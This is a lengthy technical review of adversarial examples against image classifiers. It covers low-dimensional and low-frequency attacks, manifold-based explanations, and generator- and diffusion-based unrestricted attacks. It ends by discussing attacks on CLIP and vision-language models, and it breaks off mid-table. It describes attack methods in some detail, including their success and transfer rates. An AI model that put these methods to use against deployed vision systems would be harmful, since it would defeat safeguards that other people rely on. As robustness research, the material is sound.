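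Success fell markedly only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the dimensions. At 10%, an attacker with an l₂ limit keeps about a third of the effective limit, and one with an l∞ limit keeps a tenth. That is still enough if the original limit was many times larger than necessary, so the threshold depends on the original limit.

Attack programs often clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which can push a change out of the subspace it was restricted to. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) rechecked an earlier method that counts independent adversarial directions by building perpendicular vectors. After clipping, no pair of vectors was still perpendicular in any of 100 images. Subspaces made of selected pixels don't have this problem, because clipping one pixel doesn't change the others.

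*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that adversarial examples become easier to make as image resolution rises. On one of its datasets, the mean squared pixel change needed for an untargeted attack fell by a factor of about 15 as the resolution went from 64 to 400. If those figures are widths in pixels, the larger image has so many more pixels that the total l₂ length of the change grew by a factor of about 1.6, so the attack became easier only in the sense that each pixel had to change less.

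### Three random directions and three meaningful ones

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, so with a random subspace of d = 3, the factor √(n/d) is 224. An attacker limited to three random directions would need a perturbation of length 672 to match one who can change every pixel within a commonly used l₂ limit of 3. No two images are that far apart, since the distance between an entirely black image and an entirely white one is √150,528, or about 388. Yet in tests by Engstrom and colleagues, rotations and shifts, which have only three parameters, made an ImageNet network misclassify most images.

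The puzzle goes away once alignment and length come in alongside dimension. The first-order gain from the best step of length ε is ε‖Pg‖, where g is the adversarial gradient and Pg its projection onto the subspace. It can also be written as

ε α ‖g‖, with α = ‖Pg‖/‖g‖

The alignment α is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace. For a random subspace it is about √(d/n), and dimension enters the formula only in this way. For other subspaces it can be anything from 0 to 1. A subspace of meaningful changes need not be well aligned with the gradient. In the earlier four-pixel example, the two-dimensional subspace of brightness and contrast changes has an alignment of 0.67, slightly below the 0.71 typical of a random plane.

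A change's length can make up for poor alignment with the gradient. Suppose a rotation changes the pixels by a root-mean-square average of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its l₂ length is 0.1 × 388, or about 39, which is 13 times the common limit of 3. Many networks fail long before that limit. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel fooled an ImageNet ResNet50 on photographs of goldfish and white sharks with pixel-wise changes that had an average length of 0.149. A change no better aligned with the gradient than three random directions would have to be about 224 times as long, or about 33, so a rotation of length 39 could fool the network even with alignment that poor. This estimate is rough, since it uses only two classes of images and applies a linear approximation well beyond the range where it is accurate, but it suggests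 that length explains a large part of the difference.

The linear approximation breaks down for large rotations because the path traced by the rotated image curves away from the tangent space at the starting image. If stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave of wavelength λ shift sideways by s, the cosine of the angle between the actual pixel change and the original tangent direction is cos(πs/λ). This falls to 0.71 after a quarter of a wavelength and to zero after half a wavelength, when none of the change lies along the original tangent. A 30-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 52 pixels, many times the wavelength of fine detail. The attacker still chooses only three numbers, but the resulting changes spread over many more than three dimensions.

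### When a few directions are enough

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, extend the linear argument to classifiers with curved boundaries. They consider images that a two-label classifier scores as positive, and define the margin of an image as f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, its score divided by the length of the gradient. For a linear classifier, this is the distance to the boundary. They then look for subspaces whose alignment is at least α on all but a share δ of the images. If the gradient does not change too quickly, the share of images that an attacker can fool within the subspace is at least

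(share of images with margin at most αε/2) − δ − γ

where γ is the share of images with a very weak gradient. The factor of a half allows for the gradient weakening along the way.

The guarantee holds only for lengths up to αβ/L, where β is the minimum gradient length on the remaining images and L limits how fast the gradient can change. For a poorly aligned subspace, it therefore covers only short changes, which are the least likely to succeed there. The theorem probably doesn't cover large rotations. Some condition like this is unavoidable because an attacker who can move only along a few straight lines may never reach the region with the wrong label, for example if that region is a ball.

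For random subspaces, the theory works well with hundreds of dimensions but badly with three. Dohmatob and colleagues consider a linear classifier on random Gaussian inputs, where √n random directions and a change of length n^{1/4} are enough to flip about 68% of the positive inputs. With n = 150,528, there are 388 directions and the change has a length of about 20, while a typical input has a length of about 388. With three random directions, their probability bound gives at most about 55% confidence of any positive alignment.

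An attacker can do better by choosing directions that matter for many images at once. Dohmatob and colleagues scale each image's gradient to length one and find the directions along which these gradients vary most. If a few such directions account for 90% of the total variance, their theorem guarantees an alignment of at least 0.5 on about 87% of images. This helps explain universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. In tests that included a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 8s, one direction stood out far above the rest, and the measured fooling rates were at least as high as the theory's lower bounds. The theory covers only two labels, and its results for neural networks assume that weights stay close to their random starting values, which is often untrue in practice.

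*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) finds the seven directions, out of 784, to which a network responds most strongly. Removing these directions from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two-thirds of the perturbations' effect, while removing seven random directions eliminated almost none of it. If the effect is roughly linear and the perturbations follow the gradient, the alignment of those seven directions is about 0.8, compared with 0.09 for a random subspace of the same size.

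### Low frequencies

Smooth patterns are a useful test case because they are neither random nor tied to a recognisable change such as a rotation. The cosine transform splits a change into waves of different frequencies. Keeping only the lowest-frequency waves gives a subspace of smooth changes that is the same for every image.

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) projected the gradient onto such subspaces and searched for the smallest change that fooled an ImageNet network. The third column below is the square root of the ratio between their average squared pixel changes, and the last column is the scaling law's prediction for a random subspace.

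| Dimensions | Success rate | Length, relative to free attack | Expected for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 2.4 | 32 |

The low-frequency attack used a 64th of the dimensions and still fooled the network on every image. Its perturbations were only 1.6 times as long as unrestricted ones, compared with 8 times for a random subspace of the same size. Under a linear approximation, the low-frequency subspace is about five times as aligned with the gradient as a random one. The last row probably makes the attack look stronger than it is, because its average covers only successful attacks and so leaves out the most difficult images.

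The restriction can even help an attacker who has to guess. Guo and colleagues added random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often a ResNet-50 changed its label. The label changed least often when the noise was spread over all 150,528 dimensions and most often when it was confined to 2,352 low-frequency dimensions. Limiting a black-box attack to low frequencies cut the queries it needed by a factor of two to four. The restriction rules out the most effective changes, but an attacker with few tries would rarely find those anyway.

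These results could in principle come from searching fewer dimensions, regardless of which ones. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by comparing equal numbers of low, middle, high and randomly selected frequencies. Low frequencies did best of the four every time. A free attack still did better than all four against an undefended network, and the low-frequency attack beat it mainly on networks with defences. Adversarial training had greatly weakened the free attack but had done little against smooth changes, probably because the training rarely produced them.

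On CIFAR-10, where images have far fewer frequencies, the restriction only weakened the attack. Against an adversarially trained network that misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images, the unrestricted attack succeeded 54.6% of the time. Keeping 16 of the 1,024 frequencies in each colour channel lowered this to 26.5%. The attack still did better than it could have with 16 random pixels, where the l∞ rule would shrink its effective limit by a factor of 64.

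Smooth changes are also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations were visible at an l∞ limit of 16/255, while unrestricted perturbations of the same size were not. The advantage of smooth changes at a fixed limit therefore comes partly from how the limit measures size.

Later studies suggest that the most effective frequencies depend on the network. According to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples are most effective against convolutional networks, and the low and middle ones are most effective against transformers. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with an l∞ limit of 8/255. Low-frequency attacks succeeded on 79.0% of 400 samples and high-frequency ones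 on 82.3%. With a limit this large, either part of the spectrum seems to contain enough of the gradient for most attacks to succeed.

### Are changes that keep an image natural less dangerous?

A rotated or mildly recoloured photograph still looks like a photograph. Natural images fill only a tiny part of pixel space, and researchers often picture them as a thin curved surface, called the image manifold. Structured changes move an image roughly along this surface, while noise moves it off the surface. If networks were much less sensitive to movement along the surface than off it, structured attacks would have more difficulty fooling them.

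In the dimpled manifold account of Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole image manifold, then presses shallow dimples into it so that each training image ends up on the correct side. Because the boundary lies almost flat against the manifold, an attacker can cross it with a short step off the manifold but has to travel much further along the manifold to reach the other class. This would explain why adversarial perturbations are so small and why they look like noise instead of like the target class. On this account, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

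To test the account, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Small changes to the code give directions along the manifold. They then ran a gradient attack once without restriction, once with every step projected onto these directions, and once with any movement along these directions removed from every step.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
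|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimensions / all dimensions | 16 / 784 | 128 / 3,072 | 3,584 / 150,528 |
| Average length, free attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Average length, along the manifold | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| Average length, off the manifold | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Ratio, along the manifold to free | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Expected ratio, random subspace | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Attacks along the manifold had to be 3.6 to 6.2 times as long as unrestricted attacks, but the scaling law predicts a large ratio for any subspace with so few dimensions. Compared with a random subspace of the same size, the manifold directions were more vulnerable on MNIST, somewhat less vulnerable on CIFAR-10 and slightly more vulnerable on ImageNet. The measurements therefore show no consistent protection beyond what the number of dimensions explains. Shamir and colleagues give the random baseline themselves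 for a related measurement, and they attribute the MNIST result to the digits being easy to separate with a linear classifier.

The approximation of the manifold is also a problem. On ImageNet, the average distance between a photograph and its reconstruction was 38.8, or 260 times the length of the average adversarial perturbation. The directions come from the reconstruction, so they may not match the directions along the real manifold at the photograph.

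Attacks along the manifold did look different from attacks off it. On CIFAR-10, an attack along the manifold that turned "plane" into "bird" recoloured the plane and shortened its wings, whereas the attack off the manifold added faint noise around the object. This fits the idea that people would recognise changes along the manifold.

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) compares gradients with a random baseline in another setting, reconstructing typical training images from a classifier. It takes the manifold directions from an image generator and finds that the classifier's gradients are often poorly aligned with them.

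### A proof for small networks

The dimpled manifold account is partly intuition, but Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove a version of it in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They assume that all the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, that ℓ of the n input directions are at right angles to it, and that training changes only the first of the network's two layers.

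Gradient descent updates each neuron's weights by adding multiples of training images. All those images lie in the data subspace, so the part of the weights at right angles to it never changes. It keeps its random starting values, and the trained network stays sensitive to directions that carry no information about the label. If k of the m neurons are active for an image, the part of the gradient off the data subspace has a length of at least

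√(kℓ / 2mn)

with a probability of at least 1 − e^{−ℓ/16}. With half the neurons active and 90% of the directions off the data, that is at least 0.47. For data points of length around √n that lie close to the boundary, a change far shorter than the point itself could then be enough.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also prove that moving along a single direction off the data subspace can flip the label of any image in it. The direction is the same for every image, and only the distance varies. The theorem assumes that ℓ is at least 32(m − 1)log(m²n), which limits the network to three hidden neurons for inputs of 784 pixels and about 200 for ImageNet-sized inputs. They describe this condition as a limitation of their proof technique. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) also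 studies two-layer networks, and proves that extra dimensions off the data leave ordinary accuracy unchanged but make attacks in those directions easier.

The proof suggests starting with smaller weights or adding a penalty that shrinks weights during training. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Attacks off the data subspace then needed larger changes, but attacks within it were almost unaffected. If this carries over to larger networks, such remedies would do little against rotations and recolourings, which mostly produce other plausible images.

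Real images do not lie in a flat subspace. On CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variation, so training still affects the remaining directions, though only weakly. Melamed and colleagues pose as an open problem whether the result holds for curved manifolds.

### Other explanations

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that accounts based on leaving the manifold cannot be complete, because earlier experiments also found adversarial examples on the manifold. Successful rotations and recolourings support this objection. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) instead links vulnerability to the combination of classes that are hard to separate along the manifold and training that progresses much faster in some directions than in others. Shamir and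 colleagues acknowledge one major gap in their own account, which does not explain why the same perturbation often fools networks with different designs and training images.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class is too large. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident in a chosen class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied along only 10 to 20. A set that extends along nearly every dimension of pixel space passes close to every image, so a short step is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, the sets had fewer dimensions in networks that resisted attacks better, although the most robust network's sets still had about 250.

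The correlation is informative, but the direction of causation is less clear. The search starts from noise, which already varies in every dimension, and stops as soon as it reaches the set. If the set lies close to every starting point, the final images are still mostly noise and will show a high dimension for that reason alone. The high dimension may therefore partly reflect the short distance it is supposed to explain.

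## How do structured examples differ from unrestricted ones?

A structured adversarial example starts from a labelled photograph and changes it in a specified way, so researchers usually assume that the label still holds. An unrestricted example needs neither a photograph nor a specified change, so someone has to look at the picture and decide what it shows. Image generators have made unrestricted examples easy to produce, but in many studies of them, researchers ask people whether an image looks edited rather than what it shows.

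### Any image that people get right and the model gets wrong

Brown and colleagues proposed a bird-or-bicycle contest in which attackers can see a model's code and weights, and one confident mistake is enough to defeat the model. The model must also classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly, so that defenders can't abstain on everything.

The contest depends heavily on human labels. The organisers chose two classes that people rarely confuse, and they dropped every image the labellers disagreed on. They also planned to accept at most ten attack images a day from each team, because people had to judge each one.

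Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give a formal definition. Let o(x) be the label that people give image x, f(x) the classifier's label, and O the set of images that look realistic to people. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

{ x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

This set includes even ordinary test photographs that the model misclassifies. The hard part for an attacker is producing members of the set on demand.

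### Images made from scratch

Song and colleagues were the first to do this with a generative model and no starting photograph. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their generator g takes a list of random numbers z and a label y, and returns an image of that class. The attacker fixes y, picks a wrong label y′ and searches for the z that minimises

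−log f(y′ | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · mean of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ log c(y | g(z, y))

Here f(y′ | ·) is the target classifier's confidence in the wrong label y′, so the term with f pushes the image towards that label. The term with z⁰ keeps z near a random starting point, since otherwise every search might end at the same image. The term with c uses another classifier, trained alongside the generator, to keep the image recognisable as y. This works only if c and f make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assume.

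Song and colleagues tested the attack on two MNIST networks with certificates, proofs that no change within an l∞ limit of 0.1 can alter the label the network gives a particular digit. For the stronger network, the certificates covered 94.2% of the test digits. They generated 1,000 images of each digit that fooled this network and showed each image to five online workers, who could also answer that it showed no digit. The majority saw the intended digit in 88.8% of cases. The certificates remain correct because they cover only images close to the given digits, and the generated images are not.

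Agreement varied widely between digits. When the generator was supposed to draw a 1, the workers agreed only 57.3% of the time for the stronger network and 48.3% for the other. About half of those attacks had therefore spoiled the digit instead of fooling the classifier.

Most of the images also exploited weaknesses specific to one network. Song and colleagues took images that fooled an adversarially trained MNIST network, kept those whose label people had confirmed, and gave them to five other networks, which classified between 77.1% and 95.1% of them correctly. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) points out that Song and colleagues' generator stays fixed during the attack, so a classifier that trains on its output soon learns to handle it. The paper's own method trains the generator against the classifier. The paper reports that this attack succeeded 80% of the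 time and that standard adversarial training did not stop it.

### Editing a face by its attributes

Some attacks start from a photograph and use a neural network to alter it, which places them between simple changes such as rotation and images generated from scratch. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) used networks that edit named attributes of a face, such as age or the presence of glasses. Each attribute is controlled by a number, like a slider. The attacker differentiates through the classifier and the editing network to find how these numbers affect the classifier's loss, then adjusts them accordingly.

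The target was a gender classifier with 99.7% accuracy. The table shows its accuracy on 500 edited faces, for this search and for the worst of ten random slider settings. The first four rows use an editing network called a Fader Network, and the last two use another called AttGAN.

| Attributes the attacker can edit | Gradient search | Worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
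| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Random edits with the Fader Networks caused few errors, so the attack's errors come from the choice of setting rather than from flaws in the edited pictures. With AttGAN, ten random tries worked much better than gradient search on five attributes and about equally well on six. Gradient search probably got stuck in a local optimum, as it does for rotations.

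An attack through a single slider shows fairly clearly what changes the classifier's answer, such as the shape of a nose. The result is harder to interpret than one from an attack that changes an angle, because editing networks do not separate attributes cleanly. Joshi and colleagues describe this imperfect separation as a main obstacle. For example, a slider labelled "age" may also change the hair or skin.

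The moustache slider raises a different problem. The success rates are calculated on the assumption that an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, but people use moustaches to judge gender too. If an attack adds one to a woman's face and the classifier answers "male", many viewers might agree.

Joshi and colleagues also report that their best attack did better than PGD, which left the classifier at 26.2% accuracy. They gave PGD an l∞ limit of 1.74. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, that limit allows almost any image, so PGD should have succeeded nearly every time. That it didn't suggests PGD was poorly tuned, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of editing attributes.

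### Colour hints and borrowed textures

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* uses a network that colours black-and-white photographs. The network takes the image's lightness and a few hints (spots of colour at chosen positions) and fills in the remaining colours. When the attack could change the network's weights, the colours became unrealistic. In one case a grey road turned blue, and a classifier labelled the picture of a car as a tench, a type of fish. The final attack adjusts only the hints and their positions.

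To keep the colours plausible, the attack divides the image into eight groups of similar colours. The colourisation network estimates how likely each colour is at each pixel. Its predictions are nearly certain for a road, for example, while many colours are plausible for an umbrella. The attack places 50 hints with the original colours in the groups where the predictions are most certain. ColorFool keeps colours plausible with hand-written rules, whereas this attack uses what a network has learned about photographs.

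A companion attack transfers texture from another photograph. It picks a similar photograph of the wrong class and changes the original to bring certain correlations between a network's internal features closer to those of the chosen photograph. It stops after a few steps because more would make the altered image look like a painting.

The colour and texture attacks both forced a chosen wrong label at least 98% of the time when they had access to the network. On two other networks, images made against ResNet-50 succeeded 29% and 31% of the time for the colour attack, and 25% and 35% for the texture attack. The rates were 17% and 13% for a standard iterative pixel-wise attack, and 5% and 9% for stAdv's warps.

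More realistic colours made the attack weaker. With hints in one colour group, 52.3% of the images still fooled ResNet-50 after JPEG compression, and people chose the altered image as the realistic one in 42.7% of comparisons. With hints in all eight groups, 38.2% of the images still fooled the network, and people chose the altered image in 47.6% of comparisons.

### Diffusion models

Current attacks mostly use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used one, works on a compressed version of the image called a latent. A separate encoder produces the latent, and a decoder turns it back into an image. Attacks differ in what they alter, such as the noise or the latent, and in how they keep the result close to a natural picture.

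*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) skips the noise. It encodes a photograph, alters the latent directly to raise a classifier's loss, and decodes the result. The latent of a 256 by 256 image has 4,096 numbers, compared with 196,608 pixel values, and small changes to it tend to decode into smooth changes in the image. The attack smooths the latent change every ten steps and penalises pixels that change by more than 16/255.

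*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a photograph 20 of the 50 steps towards noise, alters the latent, and then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. Because the model has learned what natural images look like, removing the noise also repairs some of the damage. The attack changes only the low-frequency part of the latent, prompts the model with the name of the true class, and penalises LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which measures how much two images differ in a neural network's internal features, adjusted to match people's judgements of similarity.

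Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start from a text label instead of a photograph, so their images are fully unrestricted. At each step, the method roughly predicts the finished picture, checks how the classifier would respond and adjusts the noisy image accordingly. It also generates an ordinary picture from the same noise in parallel and limits the l₂ distance between the two, using the ordinary picture in place of an original photograph.

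Pan and colleagues compared several kinds of attack on 1,000 ImageNet-type images. The attacks had access to a ResNet-50, and the error rates below are averages over ten other networks. PI-FGSM is a pixel-wise attack designed to transfer between networks, and DiffAttack is an earlier diffusion attack. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the features of a whole set of images with those of a reference set. Lower FID and LPIPS values are better.

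| Images | Error rate on unseen networks | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10.6% | 57.8 | – |
| PI-FGSM (pixel-wise) | 48.7% | 97.9 | 0.136 |
| ReColorAdv (recolouring) | 39.4% | 63.4 | 0.154 |
| Colourisation network | 40.9% | 65.7 | 0.156 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 60.9% | 62.6 | 0.137 |
| IDATA (diffusion) | 62.7% | 59.8 | 0.133 |

The diffusion attacks had error rates about 20 points higher than the two colour attacks, with slightly better quality scores. These rates include the 10.6% of unaltered images that the networks got wrong. Pan and colleagues credit part of the transfer to the low-frequency restriction, but their test of the components contradicts this. Adding the restriction made the images look better, improving LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138, but slightly weakened the attack, lowering the average error rate from 67.3% to 65.0%.

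Success rates from different papers are not comparable. In tests by Shaar and colleagues, DiffAttack images made against ResNet-50 fooled eight other networks 45.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.9% in the table above. Their own attack reached 88.7%, and the best pixel-wise attack they tried reached 82.2%.

Some of that lead may come from larger changes. Shaar and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. The nominal limit is 16/255, or about 0.063. An image's root-mean-square change cannot be greater than its largest change, so the typical image exceeds the limit. The penalty discourages this but does not prevent it. Much of the change comes from compression, since encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack already alters it by about 0.050.

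### Three settings compared

| | Pixel-wise | Structured | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | A labelled photograph | A labelled photograph | None required |
| Degrees of freedom | One per pixel value, or 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image | From two for a shift of hue and saturation to 100,352 for a free warp | No fixed number; in practice, the size of a generator's input |
| What limits the change | A norm limit | The family and the range of its parameters | People must still agree on the label; in practice, also what the generator can draw |
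| Who checks the label | Usually nobody, because the change is small | Usually nobody, because researchers choose a range they consider safe | People, one image at a time |
| Can a failure be traced to a named factor? | Rarely | Yes for an angle or a hue, much less for a free warp | Rarely, unless the generator has named controls |

Attribute editing, colourisation and most diffusion attacks fall between the last two columns. They start from a labelled photograph, but the possible changes are whatever a trained network can produce, a set that nobody can define explicitly. A failure on a diffusion image shows that the classifier is wrong about that image, but not which of the many small differences from the original caused the error.

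### Does the picture still show the same thing?

An attack that greatly changes an image may also change what the image shows. The classifier's new answer is then correct, so the attack has failed, but the success rate still counts it as a success. Structured attacks also have this problem when their limits are loose. For example, Luo and colleagues' repeated warps flattened a rugby ball almost beyond recognition. The problem is worse with generators, because they can turn one object into another without visible flaws.

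An attack can also fool the generator instead of the classifier. Hu and colleagues note that when an attacker optimises through all the steps of a diffusion model, it is hard to tell whether the result is an adversarial example for the classifier or for the diffusion model. In the second case, the picture no longer matches the prompt, so the classifier may be right to reject the label.

Only people can settle such cases, and most of the studies did not ask them to:

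| Study | What people saw | What they had to decide | Does it test the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | One generated image, five workers each | Which digit or gender it shows, if any | Yes |
| *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* | An original and an altered photograph for three seconds; 598 workers in all | Which one looks realistic | No |
| Shaar and colleagues | One photograph at a time; eight people | Whether it is original or modified | No |

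Whether an altered image looks realistic is separate from whether it keeps its correct label. A dog with green fur is obviously edited but is still a dog. A realistic photograph of a volleyball is useless as an adversarial image of a rugby ball because it shows a different object.

The studies of realism test whether a person would notice the attack. Shaar and colleagues' participants judged 91.5% of unaltered photographs to be original, compared with 57.0% of images altered by DiffAttack, 19.2% of those altered by a standard pixel-wise attack and 19.0% of those altered by Shaar and colleagues' own attack. Their attack works in the latent space of a generator, but this did not make it hard to see. Shaar and colleagues acknowledge that eight participants are too few for precise figures, but the gap between 91.5% and 19.0% is very large.

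### Can a learned distance replace the human check?

Human checks are slow, so most papers rely on scores such as LPIPS. A low LPIPS means that a particular network produces similar features for two images. The images can still show different objects, because a small change in the right place can turn a 1 into a 7.

These scores are also vulnerable to the kind of attack they are used to measure. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how often similarity measures agreed with people about which of two images was closer to a reference image. DreamSim, a recent measure built from three large networks, agreed 96.2% of the time, but only 0.5% of the time after changes of at most 4/255 to the reference image. R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS trained to resist such attacks, fell from 71.6% to 16.2%.

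In that experiment, an almost invisible change makes the measure rate two images as different. An attacker who wants a good LPIPS score needs the reverse, a visible change that barely affects the score. Another test by Croce and colleagues suggests that this is also possible. They altered a plain grey image until CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, rated it as very similar to a photograph, although a person would see only noise. The test used CLIP and not LPIPS, but it is a reason for caution about Pan and colleagues' results, since their attack minimises LPIPS directly and they then report LPIPS as evidence of quality.

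Adversarial training makes the measures more reliable. Croce and colleagues' best version of CLIP that was not trained on similarity judgements agreed with people 92.3% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the ordinary version. Under attack, it still agreed with them 81.9% of the time. But on a second dataset, of small distorted image patches, the attack reduced its agreement from 74.1% to 26.8%.

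### A learned distribution of harmless changes

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2024), respond to the problem by replacing distance with probability. A common pixel-wise attack looks for an image x that is close to the original x₀ and has a low value of h(x), a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label. They show that this is like drawing samples from

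p(x) ∝ exp(−c₁‖x − x₀‖²) · exp(−c₂h(x))

The factor containing x₀ is a bell curve centred on the original image. It falls off at the same rate in every direction in pixel space, so it has the same faults as an l₂ limit.

The formula also explains why attacks on robust classifiers tend to produce images that no longer fit their original label. When Zhang and his co-authors sampled from the factor with h alone, an ordinary MNIST network gave blurred shapes, but an adversarially trained one gave clear digits of the target class. Fooling the robust network therefore pulls the image towards a real example of the wrong digit. In their figures, pixel-wise attacks left shadows of the target digit on the original.

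To fix this, they replaced the bell curve with a generative model of harmless variants. For each MNIST digit, they made many shifted, rotated and smoothly distorted copies and trained a model on them. The model gives high probability to images that resemble these copies, even if their pixel values are far from the original's. For each ImageNet photograph, they instead fine-tuned a diffusion model on that photograph alone.

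One study generated 1,800 MNIST images with each method and asked five annotators to name the digit. It adjusted every attack so that people would recognise the original digit about 90% of the time, which makes the comparison much fairer than giving every attack the same norm limit would.

| | PGD | stAdv | Learned distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People name the original digit | 88.4% | 90.1% | 92.6% |
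| Fools the attacked network | 25.3% | 29.4% | 100% |
| Fools an unseen, adversarially trained ResNet | 7.2% | 11.5% | 18.5% |
| Fools an unseen, certified network | 10.7% | 20.8% | 39.2% |

The 100% success rate is partly by design, because the method discards samples that do not fool the attacked network. The transfer rates are more informative, but they need to be corrected for images that people no longer recognise as the original digit. For PGD, people failed to name the original digit in 11.6% of judgements, which is more than its 7.2% success rate against the unseen ResNet, so all of those successes could be digits that people misread too. For the learned distribution, at least 11.1% must be real successes, even if every misread digit also fooled the ResNet. Few papers publish both numbers, so readers can rarely make this correction.

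On ImageNet, annotators saw an original and an altered photograph and picked the one they thought was altered. Guessing would make them wrong half the time. They were wrong 25% to 31% of the time for the learned distribution, depending on how strongly the attack pushed towards misclassification, compared with 16.9% for the colourisation attack, 6.7% for ColorFool and 2.6% for Natural Color Fool. But Natural Color Fool had the highest average success rate on unseen and defended networks, at 66.2%, compared with 52% to 60% for the learned distribution.

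How often people notice the colourisation attack depends heavily on the study's design. In the original evaluation, they only had to say which image looked realistic, and they chose the altered one almost half the time. People seem far better at noticing the edit when asked to find it.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of harmless changes is subjective. In the MNIST version, the choice is a list of transformations, much like a structured family, and its ranges need equally careful limits. The diffusion version has no list to inspect, and the ImageNet annotators did not have to identify what the altered photographs showed.

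## Are large vision and vision-language models fooled too?

Structured changes fool large models too, and the worst change an attacker can find does much more damage than a random one. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that random lighting changes lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 93% to 67%, while lighting chosen to mislead it lowered accuracy to 51%. Most of the evidence comes from open models released by 2025, and it is unclear whether larger models are harder to fool.

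### From an image to an answer

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a phrase. To classify a picture x, a program writes a phrase yᵢ such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible label and picks the label with the highest

cos(E_v(x), E_t(yᵢ))

where E_v is the image encoder, E_t is the text encoder and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. This is zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. If the cosine is 0.27 for "dog" and 0.25 for "wolf", an attacker only has to change the difference by a little over 0.02. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so researchers usually train a simple classifier on its embeddings.

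*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model, which answers in words. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into embeddings, and a projector converts them into a form that a language model can read alongside the question. Image changes that disturb the encoder's output can therefore change the model's answer.

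For multiple-choice questions, researchers can compare the probabilities the model gives to the options and record a flip when the most probable option changes. For free text, they often ask another language model to judge the answer, which adds that model's errors to the result. A flip can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so not every flip is a new mistake.

### Preset shifts and rotations

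*Same Answer, Different Representations* counts such flips for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions from the SEEDBench benchmark. The experiment used four separate sets of 3,500 images and a preset list of changes. The number of versions per image given below is calculated from the published trial counts.

| Change | Versions per image | Answers that changed | Images with at least one changed answer |
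|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% |
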